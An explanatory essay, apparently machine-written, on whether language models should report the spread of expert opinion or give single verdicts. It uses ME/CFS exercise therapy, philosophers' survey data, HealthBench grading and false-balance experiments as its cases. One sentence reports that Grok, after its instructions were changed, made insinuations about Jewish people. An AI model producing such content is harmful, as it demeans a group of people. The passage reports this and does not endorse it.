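# Whether language models can report expert agreement and disagreement instead of a single verdict

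## What it means for a model to report expert opinion

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that generate text one small piece at a time. People now ask these assistants questions they would once have taken to a doctor, an economist or a reference book. Specialists disagree on many of these questions. An assistant can respond with a verdict, a single conclusion that it states as its own without saying how experts divide. Or it can report the spread of expert opinion, meaning the positions held within a stated group of experts and the share of the group that holds each.

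For example, suppose someone asks an assistant whether graded exercise therapy (GET) is recommended for ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome). ME/CFS is a long-term illness of unknown cause, and its core symptom is post-exertional malaise. *Box 1 Severity of ME/CFS*, from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, defines this as a worsening of symptoms after activity that may be minimal. The worsening typically starts 12 to 48 hours later and lasts days or weeks. In GET, patients start from a level of activity they can manage and increase it in steps.

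### What the two institutes concluded

NICE's 2021 guideline advises against graded exercise therapy (GET) for people with ME/CFS. The ME Association's *Incorporating physical activity and exercise* reproduces the wording, which says clinicians should not offer any programme that uses "fixed incremental increases in physical activity or exercise", such as GET. NICE's *Rationale and impact* cites patients' reports of harm in the qualitative evidence and committee members' experience of what happens when people exceed their energy limits. NICE still allows a personalised exercise programme if a physiotherapist with ME/CFS training oversees it. The advice still stood at the last check, in NICE's *January 2025 surveillance of myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome* (2025), though the evidence NICE looked at then concerned diet.

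The German counterpart usually cited against NICE is IQWiG's *Myalgic encephalomyelitis / Chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS)* (2023). The German health ministry commissioned the report from IQWiG, a public institute that assesses treatments. The report makes no recommendation for or against GET, because only the scientific societies issue recommendations in Germany. IQWiG complained that readers kept mistaking its findings on benefit for treatment advice. It found that nobody can yet reliably weigh the benefits of GET against its harms in mild to moderate illness, and that there are no suitable data for more severe illness.

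IQWiG reached its conclusion by considering only trials in which at least 80% of participants had post-exertional malaise. That left 8 of 85 randomised trials, and GET beat standard care in two of them. The gains were small. IQWiG's *ME/CFS* (2023), a summary for the public, mentions patients who could walk a few metres further in six minutes. Neither trial recorded harm well enough to rule out serious side effects. In a preliminary version from autumn 2022, IQWiG had seen a "hint of a benefit", which it withdrew after the public comments.

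NICE says no and IQWiG declines to say, so the two institutes differ without giving opposite answers. The direct disagreement is between NICE and its medical critics, several of whom IQWiG quotes. Flottorp and colleagues argue that the trial evidence for GET had grown stronger since NICE recommended it in 2007, and that NICE set this evidence aside in favour of patient surveys and interviews. NICE's own review did find a benefit on four outcomes in adults. Leaders of medical bodies, including the Royal College of Physicians, objected that NICE's definition does not describe the personalised programmes that British clinics call GET, so part of the dispute is about what the term means. Others published their objections as *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*. When NICE paused publication in 2021, it conceded that it had not managed to produce a guideline "supported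 by all".

A question is contested here if informed experts give incompatible answers to it from current evidence. The disagreement between NICE and its critics meets that standard. The one between NICE and IQWiG meets it only partly, although IQWiG did call a similarly absolute German recommendation "questionable" because patients have a legal right to hear about alternatives.

### The same answer in four forms

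An assistant could give the verdict and stop:

> No. Graded exercise therapy is not recommended for ME/CFS, because it can make symptoms worse.

This is short and a patient can act on it. It also matches NICE. But the reader has no way of learning that the advice is British, or that any doctor rejects it. A second version adds a note of dissent:

> No. NICE advises against graded exercise therapy for ME/CFS, although some doctors disagree.

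"Some doctors" could mean two eccentrics or half the profession, and their reasons are missing. The third form lists positions with reasons:

> - NICE (England, 2021) tells clinicians not to offer graded exercise therapy for ME/CFS, because patients reported harm. It still allows personalised exercise under a specialist physiotherapist.
> - Critics, including Flottorp and colleagues, argue that trials support the therapy and that the guideline denies patients a treatment that could help them.
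> - IQWiG (Germany, 2023) makes no recommendation, because trials show small benefits in milder illness but provide too little evidence about serious harm.

This is far more informative, and it has a fault of its own. Three bullet points of equal length look like three camps of equal size. Presenting positions as equally supported when they are not is false balance, and Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, warn that models which lay out a range of views may contribute to it. One remedy they suggest is to state the support for each view alongside its content, which gives the fourth form:

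NICE recommends against offering the intervention, its critics recommend offering it, and IQWiG considers the evidence too weak to decide. The share of specialists who hold each position has not been counted. Neither NICE nor IQWiG polled specialists, so any percentages would have to come from a vote or survey elsewhere.

The gaps are deliberate, and a model pressed to fill them should not use figures from patient surveys. IQWiG cites surveys in which, on average, 51% of respondents said they had got worse after GET and about 32% said they had improved, but these are patients' reports of outcomes and don't measure how specialists divide.

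Real counts exist for some neighbouring questions. *Müdigkeit* (Baum, Lindner and colleagues, 2022), the German guideline on fatigue, prints the votes for, against and abstaining beside its recommendations. One recommendation, to check a standard set of ME/CFS criteria in patients whose unexplained fatigue has lasted three months, passed 13 to 0 with no abstentions. But an asterisk beside it leads to a dissent by four specialist societies, covering internal medicine, psychiatry and psychosomatic medicine, all of which had delegates in the guideline group. A model that reported "unanimous" would describe the vote correctly but mislead readers by omitting the dissent.

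### How a model arrives at one answer

Developers first train a language model to predict text, adjusting it on an enormous quantity of writing so that it assigns a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The trained model roughly reproduces the mix of continuations in its training text. If 60% of the relevant passages reject GET, then about 60% of the probability should go to words that reject it. This step preserves varied opinion fairly well, but it weights each view by how often it appears in the text. A view that one campaigner has posted on 500 web pages counts for more than a view that a specialist set out once in a journal.

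The program then samples one word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, recalculates the probabilities, and samples again. Suppose the first word of an answer has a 60% chance of being "No", a 25% chance of being "Yes", and a 15% chance of being "Experts", as in "Experts disagree". A quarter of readers would get an answer beginning with "Yes", and most of the others would never find out, because each later word has to follow on from the first. Operators can also make the most likely word even more likely by lowering a setting called temperature, $T$. The program raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T = 0.5$ the 60/25/15 split becomes 81/14/5, and as $T$ approaches zero, the share of readers who get "No" approaches 100%.

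Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse. A model is *distributionally pluralistic* if, over many draws, its answers match the frequencies in some population. It is *Overton-pluralistic* if a single response contains all the reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable.) A model could match a population's frequencies perfectly and still give each reader only a single verdict.

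Raw predictors make poor assistants, so developers follow up with post-training. Human raters, or a second model standing in for them, score or compare answers, and further training shifts probability towards answers that score well. In a common version there is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The ideal outcome then has a simple form: the new probability of an answer $y$ is proportional to

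$$p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is its old probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Treat the 60/25/15 split as one between whole answers, and suppose raters score the "No" answer one point above the other two. With $\beta = 0.5$ its probability is multiplied by about 7.4 before rescaling, and it rises from 60% to 92%. A mild preference among raters has nearly wiped out the alternatives.

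The scoring itself causes a second loss of information at this stage. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such methods implicitly fit the model to an average preference and treat differences between people as noise. If two raters disagree about GET, their views are combined into one number. This doesn't mean, though, that post-training must narrow every answer.

If raters instead score the "Experts disagree" answer one point higher, the same arithmetic raises it from 15% to 57%, so the direction of the change depends on which answer raters score higher.

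Many assistants also search for documents before they answer, a step known as retrieval. Search software ranks passages by how well they match the question and places the top few in the model's prompt. The word "recommended" matches NICE's list of recommendations better than IQWiG's report, since IQWiG makes no recommendations, and a passage below the cut-off contributes nothing to the answer. In *ARCagent*, Chen (2026) warns that standard retrieval can return the best-matching passage with no sign that another source disagrees, and describes software for detecting this conflict. A search might also return outdated documents, such as NICE's 2007 advice in favour of GET or IQWiG's abandoned "hint of a benefit". But retrieval can also give a model a minority view that it would otherwise have left out.

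### Records to check a model against

Testing whether a model reports expert opinion correctly requires some independent record of that opinion. Four kinds come up repeatedly.

In the PhilPapers survey, run in 2009 and 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers which positions they accept or lean towards on the central questions of their field. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago asks a standing panel of prominent economists whether they agree with statements about economic policy, and publishes each member's answer and confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attaches phrases such as "high confidence" to its findings. Its author teams agree on these phrases after judging the evidence, so the phrases don't show how many experts hold a view. Clinical guidelines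 record what a panel of clinicians, researchers and often patients advises, and a few, such as the German guideline on fatigue, include the panel's votes.

### What a good report has to get right

An answer can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so researchers need several separate tests.

The result depends first on which experts are chosen. For ME/CFS, the candidates include neurologists, psychiatrists, family doctors and researchers who run trials. According to DEGAM's *Müdigkeit S3-Leitlinie Leitlinienreport* (2022), the methods report of the German fatigue guideline, the German neurological society was invited to join the consensus process but did not take part. A tally from that process therefore cannot show what the society's members think.

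A model must also recognise whether the question is contested. Where there is consensus, meaning that a large majority of the relevant experts agree based on evidence they can inspect, listing rival positions does more harm than giving a verdict.

Coverage is the fraction of the positions actually held that appear in the answer, and validity is the fraction of the positions in the answer that are actually held. If the three positions on GET above are the full set, an answer that reports NICE's position correctly but wrongly adds that "IQWiG recommends GET" has a coverage of one third and a validity of one half.

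Calibration is how closely the shares or confidence levels in a model's answer match those measured among experts. An answer that names every camp but reports a 60/40 split as 90/10 has full coverage but poor calibration.

Finally, faithfulness is the match between what an answer attributes to experts or sources and what they say. An answer can name the right institute but misstate its view. Chen prints a sample answer in which the software reports that IQWiG found a low-certainty, short-term benefit from structured activity in some subgroups, but IQWiG's final conclusion was that the benefits and harms of GET could not be reliably weighed.

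## Who counts as an expert and when experts really disagree

A report of expert opinion needs a rule for whose opinions to include. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) counts someone as an expert in a field if they hold many true beliefs about it, far more than most people do, and have the skills to answer new questions in it.

This definition makes expert disagreement hard to report. If two camps give incompatible answers to a field's main questions, at most one can be largely right, so at least one fails the test, and nobody can say which until the dispute is over. Goldman concedes that there is also a weaker sense of the word, in which an expert is someone who thoroughly knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it, even if the expert's own conclusions are wrong. This sense suits a report of opinion better, because a person's training and publications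 give some evidence that they meet it before the question is settled.

Someone still has to choose a cut-off for expertise. *What Do Experts Know* points out that a student who has taken one chemistry course isn't a chemistry expert, and considers raising the bar to the 99.99th percentile of true belief. That would still leave 800,000 chemistry experts among eight billion people. Narrowing the group further is also a choice, and it can reverse the result.

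### Philosophers on the existence of God

Whether most experts accept theism depends on whether we count all philosophers as experts or only specialists in philosophy of religion. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 66.9% of the philosophers who answered the question about God accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 18.9% theism. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) gives survey figures showing that 77.8% of specialists in philosophy of religion endorse theism, 60.8 percentage points more than other philosophers.

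Specialists have little effect on the overall figure because there are so few of them. The published numbers imply roughly 125 among the 1,520 or so respondents who picked a side. The 77.8% leaves out specialists who gave another answer, such as agnosticism. This probably explains why *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay on the survey, puts the share of theists at 69.5%.

The essay argues for counting the specialists because they know the arguments about God in detail, while a philosopher of language may not have looked at those arguments since graduate school. The specialists clearly have more expertise in Goldman's weaker sense.

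The main objection is that specialists may be self-selected. People who already believe in God have an extra reason to spend a career on arguments about God, and people who think the matter is closed have a reason to work on something else. The specialists' figure might then reflect who enters the field much more than how study changes people's views. Among philosophers who answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for theism rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, so few seem to change their minds in mid-career. That fits selection better than persuasion, but most of these philosophers weren't specialists, and any conversions may have happened earlier, when they were students. The survey can't show whether specialists held their beliefs before they entered the field.

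Selection is also not a reason to trust the wider group instead, since a metaphysician's atheism may owe as much to upbringing as a theologian's faith does. The worry is weaker on other questions, such as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two after a reliable predictor has filled them. Decision theorists favour taking both boxes more than other philosophers do, and few of them can have entered the field because they already held a strong view on the problem.

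Even "philosophers" is a narrower group than it sounds. The survey invited 7,685 people, all in English-speaking countries or with publications in English, and 23% completed it. A good answer would therefore give both figures, say whom each covers, and mention selection. It should take the figures from the survey, because Shi and Haupt found that models playing philosophers often exaggerate the gap between specialists and everyone else.

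### Four things that look like expert disagreement

Experts really disagree only if their incompatible answers rest on the same reading of the question. Other kinds of division can look similar.

**Disagreement among the public.** Many people reject evolution, but a poll of them doesn't show how biologists divide. The patients in the dispute over GET are a harder case. Most of them are laypeople, but they know what happened to them after the therapy, which their doctors may not. Goldman compares experts with eyewitnesses, whom a juror can assess by asking whether they were at the scene and could see clearly. A patient is an eyewitness in this sense. Her report is good evidence that she got worse, but much weaker evidence that the therapy caused this or would do the same to most patients. So patients' reports belong in an answer as evidence, and a patient who has also mastered the trial literature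 has a claim to be counted as an expert.

A model's own uncertainty is different from disagreement among experts. Suppose ten experts each put the chance that a drug works at 50%. They are all unsure, but they agree completely. If five of them instead say 95% and five say 5%, the average is still 50%, but they disagree sharply. A model that reports "50% confident" could be describing either group, or it could know very little. Goldman mentions the question of whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people could only guess, and so could a model that can't do the calculation, but astronomers would agree on the answer.

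**Different readings of the question.** Part of the dispute over GET is about what the term covers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with medical risk scores, where a missing time point or a change between guideline versions can leave the right score unclear. Two doctors who use different versions may get different scores without disagreeing about the patient. Only one physician reviewed each case in the paper's audit, so it doesn't show how often doctors' scores differ for this reason.

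It is harder to tell whether philosophers really disagree about free will. In the PhilPapers survey, 59.2% of philosophers favoured compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do, and 11.2% said that there is no free will. Perhaps the two groups just mean different things by "free". One can test this by asking them narrower questions that avoid the word, such as whether people act on their own reasons without coercion, and whether someone could have acted differently given exactly the same past. If both groups give the same answers, their dispute was at least partly about a word. But they may still have a real disagreement about which kind of freedom a person needs to deserve blame.

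**Differences of value.** Suppose two doctors accept that an exercise programme helps 30% of patients slightly and makes 2% seriously worse. On a simple weighing of expected gains and losses, the programme is worth recommending if

$$0.30 \times \text{gain} > 0.02 \times \text{harm},$$

that is, if the harm is less than 15 times as bad as the gain is good. A doctor who thinks it is 10 times as bad will recommend the programme, and one who thinks it is 20 times as bad will not. They share every fact and still give opposite advice. In this situation a model should report the agreed facts and explain the trade-off, which the patient may be better placed to judge than either doctor. The actual dispute over GET is messier, because the two sides also disagree about what the evidence shows.

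Value questions may still have experts. In the same survey, 62.1% of philosophers favoured moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, specialists in ethics could be better than other people at finding moral truths. The philosophers were split on eating meat, which 48.0% thought permissible in ordinary circumstances, while 44.9% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. A report can include such questions as long as it separates the factual parts from the moral ones. Whether fish are conscious is a question of fact, and 65.3% said they are. People who agree on that may still disagree about whether eating fish is wrong.

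### How much of physicians' disagreement has a known cause

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, offers a rare chance to measure how much observed disagreement comes from causes like these. It contains medical conversations with AI-written replies, and physicians marked whether a reply met a written criterion on matters such as emergency referrals and hedging. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one reply paired with one criterion.

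The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all judgements were passes, two graders who passed cases at random at that rate would split on about 35% of them (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). So the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, though not enormously more.

Most of the obvious explanations accounted for little of the disagreement. Harsh or lenient graders barely affected the overall rate, which moved by 0.06 percentage points when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how often their cases split the graders. The criterion the physicians were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Software that used a numerical representation of each case's full text predicted which cases would divide the graders no better than chance.

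Missing information had the clearest effect. For part of the data, physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in each conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when a case had missing context or ambiguous phrasing, but the labels explained only about 3.4% of the variation. Physicians still agreed on 72% of such cases, so the label is a poor guide to whether they will disagree on any single case.

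Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect on how much the doctors disagreed when grading replies. This supports distinguishing uncertainty from disagreement, but it doesn't show that doctors agree on medical questions whose answers are unclear. The graders were judging replies against criteria, so they could all accept that a reply hedged properly and still differ over which treatment they would choose.

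Borgohain and Mariathas assign 81.8% of the variance in pass and fail marks to individual cases, meaning that neither the physician nor the criterion accounts for it. Their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so this figure includes ordinary differences between good and bad replies that both graders noticed, as well as disagreement between them. The most promising predictors of disagreement, missing information and the quality of the reply, each explained about 3% of it, and nearly all the rest has no known cause.

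Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by Jackson and colleagues (2017) in which pathologists who saw the same atypical breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the size of this effect in HealthBench is unknown. Because 94.1% of cases had only two graders, a one-to-one split could reflect two schools of medical thought or one physician's mistake. It would therefore be wrong to quote 22.5% as the share of medical questions on which doctors disagree.

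### A layperson facing rival experts

Suppose that the disagreement is real and that the right people are in the count. A reader still has to decide what to believe. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Two apparent experts contradict each other, and the layperson has no opinions about the subject that she trusts enough to judge between them. He lists five kinds of evidence that she might use:

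- the arguments that each expert gives and the replies to them
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and accreditation
- signs of interest or bias
- past track records

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a layperson, because only a specialist can check many of the premises. The layperson may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman thinks this inference is reasonable but easy to get wrong, since a polished debater can look well informed. Assistants probably make the inference harder, because they can write up both sides in the same fluent prose and supply a weak position with rebuttals that none of its defenders has offered.

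Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published reports on new cancer drugs and found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to spot.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe when it is made, but anyone there can check it on the day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right presumably knows something, and can then vouch for other experts. This method works least well on the questions where people most want help. No scheduled event will show everyone whether God exists, and it would take a good trial to show whether GET harms more patients than it helps.

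Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues for giving up the problem. On that view, a reader who learns that experts disagree should often stay undecided. If Goldman is right, an assistant with a search tool could help her by listing positions and reasons, and also by looking up who paid for the research and how earlier predictions turned out.

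### Counting experts who are not independent

Agreement from other experts matters most directly to a report that gives the share of experts holding each view. A camp's size is not always a good reason to side with it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

He shows this with Bayes' rule. Let $H$ be the claim in dispute. When expert $X$ endorses $H$, the layperson should multiply her odds on $H$ by the likelihood ratio

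$$\frac{P(X \text{ endorses } H \mid H \text{ true})}{P(X \text{ endorses } H \mid H \text{ false})}.$$

If a second expert, $Y$, then agrees, she should multiply again by

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ endorses } H \mid X \text{ endorses } H,\ H \text{ true})}{P(Y \text{ endorses } H \mid X \text{ endorses } H,\ H \text{ false})}.$$

Suppose expert $X$ endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a novice starts at even odds that a claim is true, $X$'s endorsement raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second expert, $Y$, is equally reliable and judges independently, his endorsement raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if $Y$ always follows $X$, he would agree whether the claim was true or false, so she stays at 80%. The same holds if $Y$ follows $X$ only 40% of the time, provided he is equally likely to do so whether $X$ is right or wrong. $Y$'s agreement adds evidence for the claim only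 if he is more likely to agree with $X$ when $X$ is right than when $X$ is wrong.

Most experts fall somewhere between clones and strangers. Suppose $n$ experts each estimate some quantity, their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two of them have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

An average of $m$ fully independent experts would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

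$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

With 100 experts and $r = 0.5$, $m$ is 100/50.5, or about 2. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because $m$ can never exceed $1/r$. Even at $r = 0.1$, the 100 experts are equivalent to only about nine independent ones.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that the experts are equally reliable, that the correlation between errors is the same for every pair, and that the estimates are combined in a plain average. Because the correlation is between errors, experts who agree because they have all found the truth don't count as dependent. For yes-or-no questions, the same formula describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't give the probability that the majority is right. The correlation $r$ is usually unknown, since measuring errors requires knowing the answer. The 0.5 here is an illustration and doesn't come from any real field.

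Still, the formula shows how a minority could count for more than a majority. Ninety experts with $r = 0.5$ are worth only about two independent experts, so ten independent experts would outweigh them. Goldman reaches the same conclusion without the formula. He says he wouldn't be inclined to tell a layperson to believe creation scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

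If 90 of 100 specialists hold a view, a calibrated report gives the share as 90%, whether or not they reached that view independently. Their independence affects how much the figure should change the reader's mind.

Several philosophers think Goldman gives too little weight to the number of experts who hold a view. John Pollock suggested to him that we should presume experts' opinions are independent of one another unless we have evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that this is a poor default because people in the same field very often absorb ideas from the same third parties. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. He argues that the formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing.

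Jennifer Lackey's defence of numbers (2013) is more detailed. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it with a story about a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. On Lackey's view, Chad's answer can still count. He may have checked Beth's working, or at least made sure first that she was good at logic, and either would be some evidence in her favour. If he copied blindly, his answer is worthless, but Lackey blames his irrationality, so she sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

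Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people use the way chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. The chance that it is male is about even, since all we have learned is that two equally good methods gave different results. If each of the millions added even a little support, we should instead be almost certain that the chicken is male.

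Barnett concludes that agreement adds no evidence when someone who knew one person's opinion could have predicted the other's with certainty. This seems to keep what is right in Lackey's argument. If Chad would have spoken up on finding a mistake, nobody could be sure in advance that he would agree with Beth, so his agreement adds some evidence. Real experts are usually more like a Chad who would speak up than like the guru's followers, and Goldman allows that near-unanimity among partly independent experts might justify siding with them.

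A model can apply Barnett's test without a value for $r$. If a hundred doctors all based their view of GET on the same two trials and the same method of analysis, anyone who had heard one doctor's view could predict most of the others' views. The model could then report how many doctors hold the view and add that it rests on two trials.

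## When to show the spread of opinion and when to give a verdict

An answer that says how many experts agree and what their agreement is based on takes longer to read than a yes or no, and most people who ask an assistant a question just want it answered. The argument for showing them the spread of expert opinion anyway has four premises.

### The argument for showing the spread

The first premise is that readers often can't weigh the evidence themselves. A patient who wanted to settle the dispute over GET from the trials would first have to decide which trials count, as IQWiG did. Some readers can do this, and an assistant can point them to the trials, but the rest have to rely on someone who has done it.

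The way experts divide on a claim is evidence about whether it is true. If 95 of 100 specialists reject a claim, that is a reason to doubt it, though a weaker one if they all took their view from the same source. This assumes that specialists do better than chance on that kind of question, which is easier to defend for drug trials than for the existence of God.

The third premise is that a verdict doesn't show how divided specialists are. "No" reads the same whether they split 97 to 3 or 55 to 45. Softening it to "probably not" doesn't help, since that could equally describe the model's own uncertainty.

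Finally, one model's verdict reaches many people. Suppose 1,000 doctors split 600 to 400 over a treatment. Patients who ask their own doctors hear the two answers in roughly that proportion, and some hear both when they get a second opinion. If they all ask one assistant that always gives the majority's answer, none of them hear the minority view from it, even though nobody has learned anything new about the treatment.

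The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather is more optimistic about single answers. In The Climate Brink's *Consensus machines* (November 2025), he points out that a search engine offers a range of results, from which people can pick the one they already agree with, while a language model is built to give the single "best" answer. On climate change, vaccines and evolution, that answer usually matches mainstream science, so he hopes that wide use of models will give people a shared picture of the facts again.

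This is a good reply for questions on which experts agree. It doesn't help with GET, where a single answer would give everyone the same side of an unresolved dispute. The Climate Brink also concedes that a model's "consensus" isn't a vote of experts, and that developers can shift it. In 2025 xAI changed the instructions of its model Grok for every user at once, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok soon began making insinuations about Jewish people.

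### The case for a verdict

People often ask questions because they have a decision to make. If a patient is deciding whether to join an exercise programme, three expert positions with reasons don't tell her what to do. In an emergency, reading through several opinions can also cause harmful delay, so a model should tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance before it says anything else.

How much a verdict costs her depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Let $p$ be the chance that a treatment works, as she would judge it after hearing everything the experts have to say. If she weighs expected gains against expected losses, treatment is worth it when

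$$\frac{\text{loss}}{\text{gain}} < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.97$ the right-hand side is about 32. She should go ahead unless a failure would be more than 32 times as bad as a success would be good, so "yes" is the right answer for nearly everyone. At $p = 0.7$ it is only 2.3, so "yes" suits a patient with little to lose but misleads one who would lose her job if she got worse. The share of experts who favour a treatment isn't the same as $p$, but a reader can hardly estimate $p$ without knowing how they divide.

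When a reader needs to make a decision, giving only a verdict is justified mainly if the experts' answer would be right for almost anyone. Otherwise, a model can give advice and report the disagreement in one sentence, such as "most specialists would advise against this, but a sizeable minority would try it in mild cases".

A second complaint is that a list of views can leave a settled question unanswered. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, "some researchers think so and others disagree" is worse than "no", because research has discredited the link. Developers also have a motive to prefer lists, which are less likely to offend anyone.

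When nearly all experts are on one side, an accurate report can avoid being evasive by giving the share who hold each view. This works only if readers take in those shares, and experiments suggest that they do so imperfectly.

### What false balance does to readers

The worry about false balance began with journalism, where reporters covering a dispute normally quote someone from each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, cites Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) among the critics who think reporters now do this automatically, even when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side. About 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, yet news reports kept quoting people who denied it, and Boykoff and Boykoff were concerned that this had distorted what the public believed.

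The public underestimates how much climate scientists agree. According to the *Consensus Handbook* (2024), people put the share of climate scientists who accept human-caused warming at around 67% on average, and only 13% of Americans know that it is above 90%. Many science teachers don't know this either, so they teach contrarian views alongside the mainstream science. But these figures can't show that balanced reporting is to blame, since people might underestimate the consensus for other reasons, such as their politics.

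Experiments can separate the causes, and the early ones gave mixed results. Readers of balanced articles on vaccines and autism perceived more disagreement among experts than readers of one-sided articles did. But Jensen and Hurley (2012) found that conflicting news articles raised people's sense of uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on another. All these studies compared articles with quite different content, and none told readers how many experts held each view.

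Koehler gave every participant an exact tally of expert opinions. In his first study, American volunteers saw how many reviews of each of ten films were positive, mixed and negative, then estimated the film's overall review score. The titles were removed. Critics had liked five of the films and were divided on the other five. One group also read two short excerpts, labelled as coming from the most positive and the most negative review.

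The excerpts gave almost no information beyond the tally, yet people who read them distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film. Koehler ran the study three times and found small to moderate effects, with $d$ (the gap between the groups' averages divided by the typical variation within a group) at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, and therefore read it. In that version, the excerpts lowered the average estimate for the well-liked films from 88.9 to 84.0 out of 100 and barely changed the estimates for the other films.

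The second study is closer to what an assistant does. It used real votes from the University of Chicago's panel of economists on four statements:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
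| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Each of the 393 participants saw one statement with its percentages, and some also saw a comment from one economist on each side. On the two divided questions, the comments made little difference. On the two questions with a consensus, participants who read the comments perceived clearly less agreement among the economists and were less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

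The comments had less effect on one of the three measures of agreement than on the others. When Koehler asked people how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the comments had no reliable effect on how well they told the consensus questions from the divided ones. This suggests that people could still use the percentages when a question required them, but that the quoted dispute influenced their general impression.

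The dissenters said little against the majority. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." A reader who saw only one comment "for" and one "against" could easily miss that the two economists might have voted for the same law.

These results count against Sorensen and colleagues' suggestion to state each position's level of support next to it. Doing so helps, since other studies that Koehler reviews found that information about the weight of expert opinion reduces the effect of false balance, but it doesn't remove the effect. A model that answers the carbon tax question with two bullet points of equal length, marked 93% and 2%, will probably leave readers thinking economists are more divided than they are.

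One test Koehler proposes is to quote each side in proportion to its size, which would take about 46 comments in favour of the carbon tax for every one against. A model can get some of the same effect by giving the majority's reasons in full and the dissent in a clause. It could also say why it mentions the dissent, for instance because the user asked for objections. Neither approach has been shown to work for chatbots. Order may also matter, because support for basing policy on the experts' view averaged 3.25 out of 5 when the agreeing comment came first and 2.87 when it came second.

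These experiments provide limited evidence. Participants earned 25 cents each for a task of a few minutes, and few people have strong feelings about the topics. Someone who already has a firm view on climate change might ignore a dissenter or seize on one. Still, opposing comments in the second study did harm where experts agreed and hardly any where they were split, so a model should set out both sides at length only when experts are split.

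### Telling people what most experts think

If quoting a dissenter makes the level of expert agreement less clear, a model could instead report the percentage of experts who agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) is the largest test of this, with 10,527 participants. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither figure.

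Before reading anything, 72% of participants underestimated the 97% figure, and the average estimate across all participants was about 12 percentage points too low. The gap ranged from 8 points in the German sample to 21 in the Chinese one. The message corrected much of this ($d = 0.47$). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read it then gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group.

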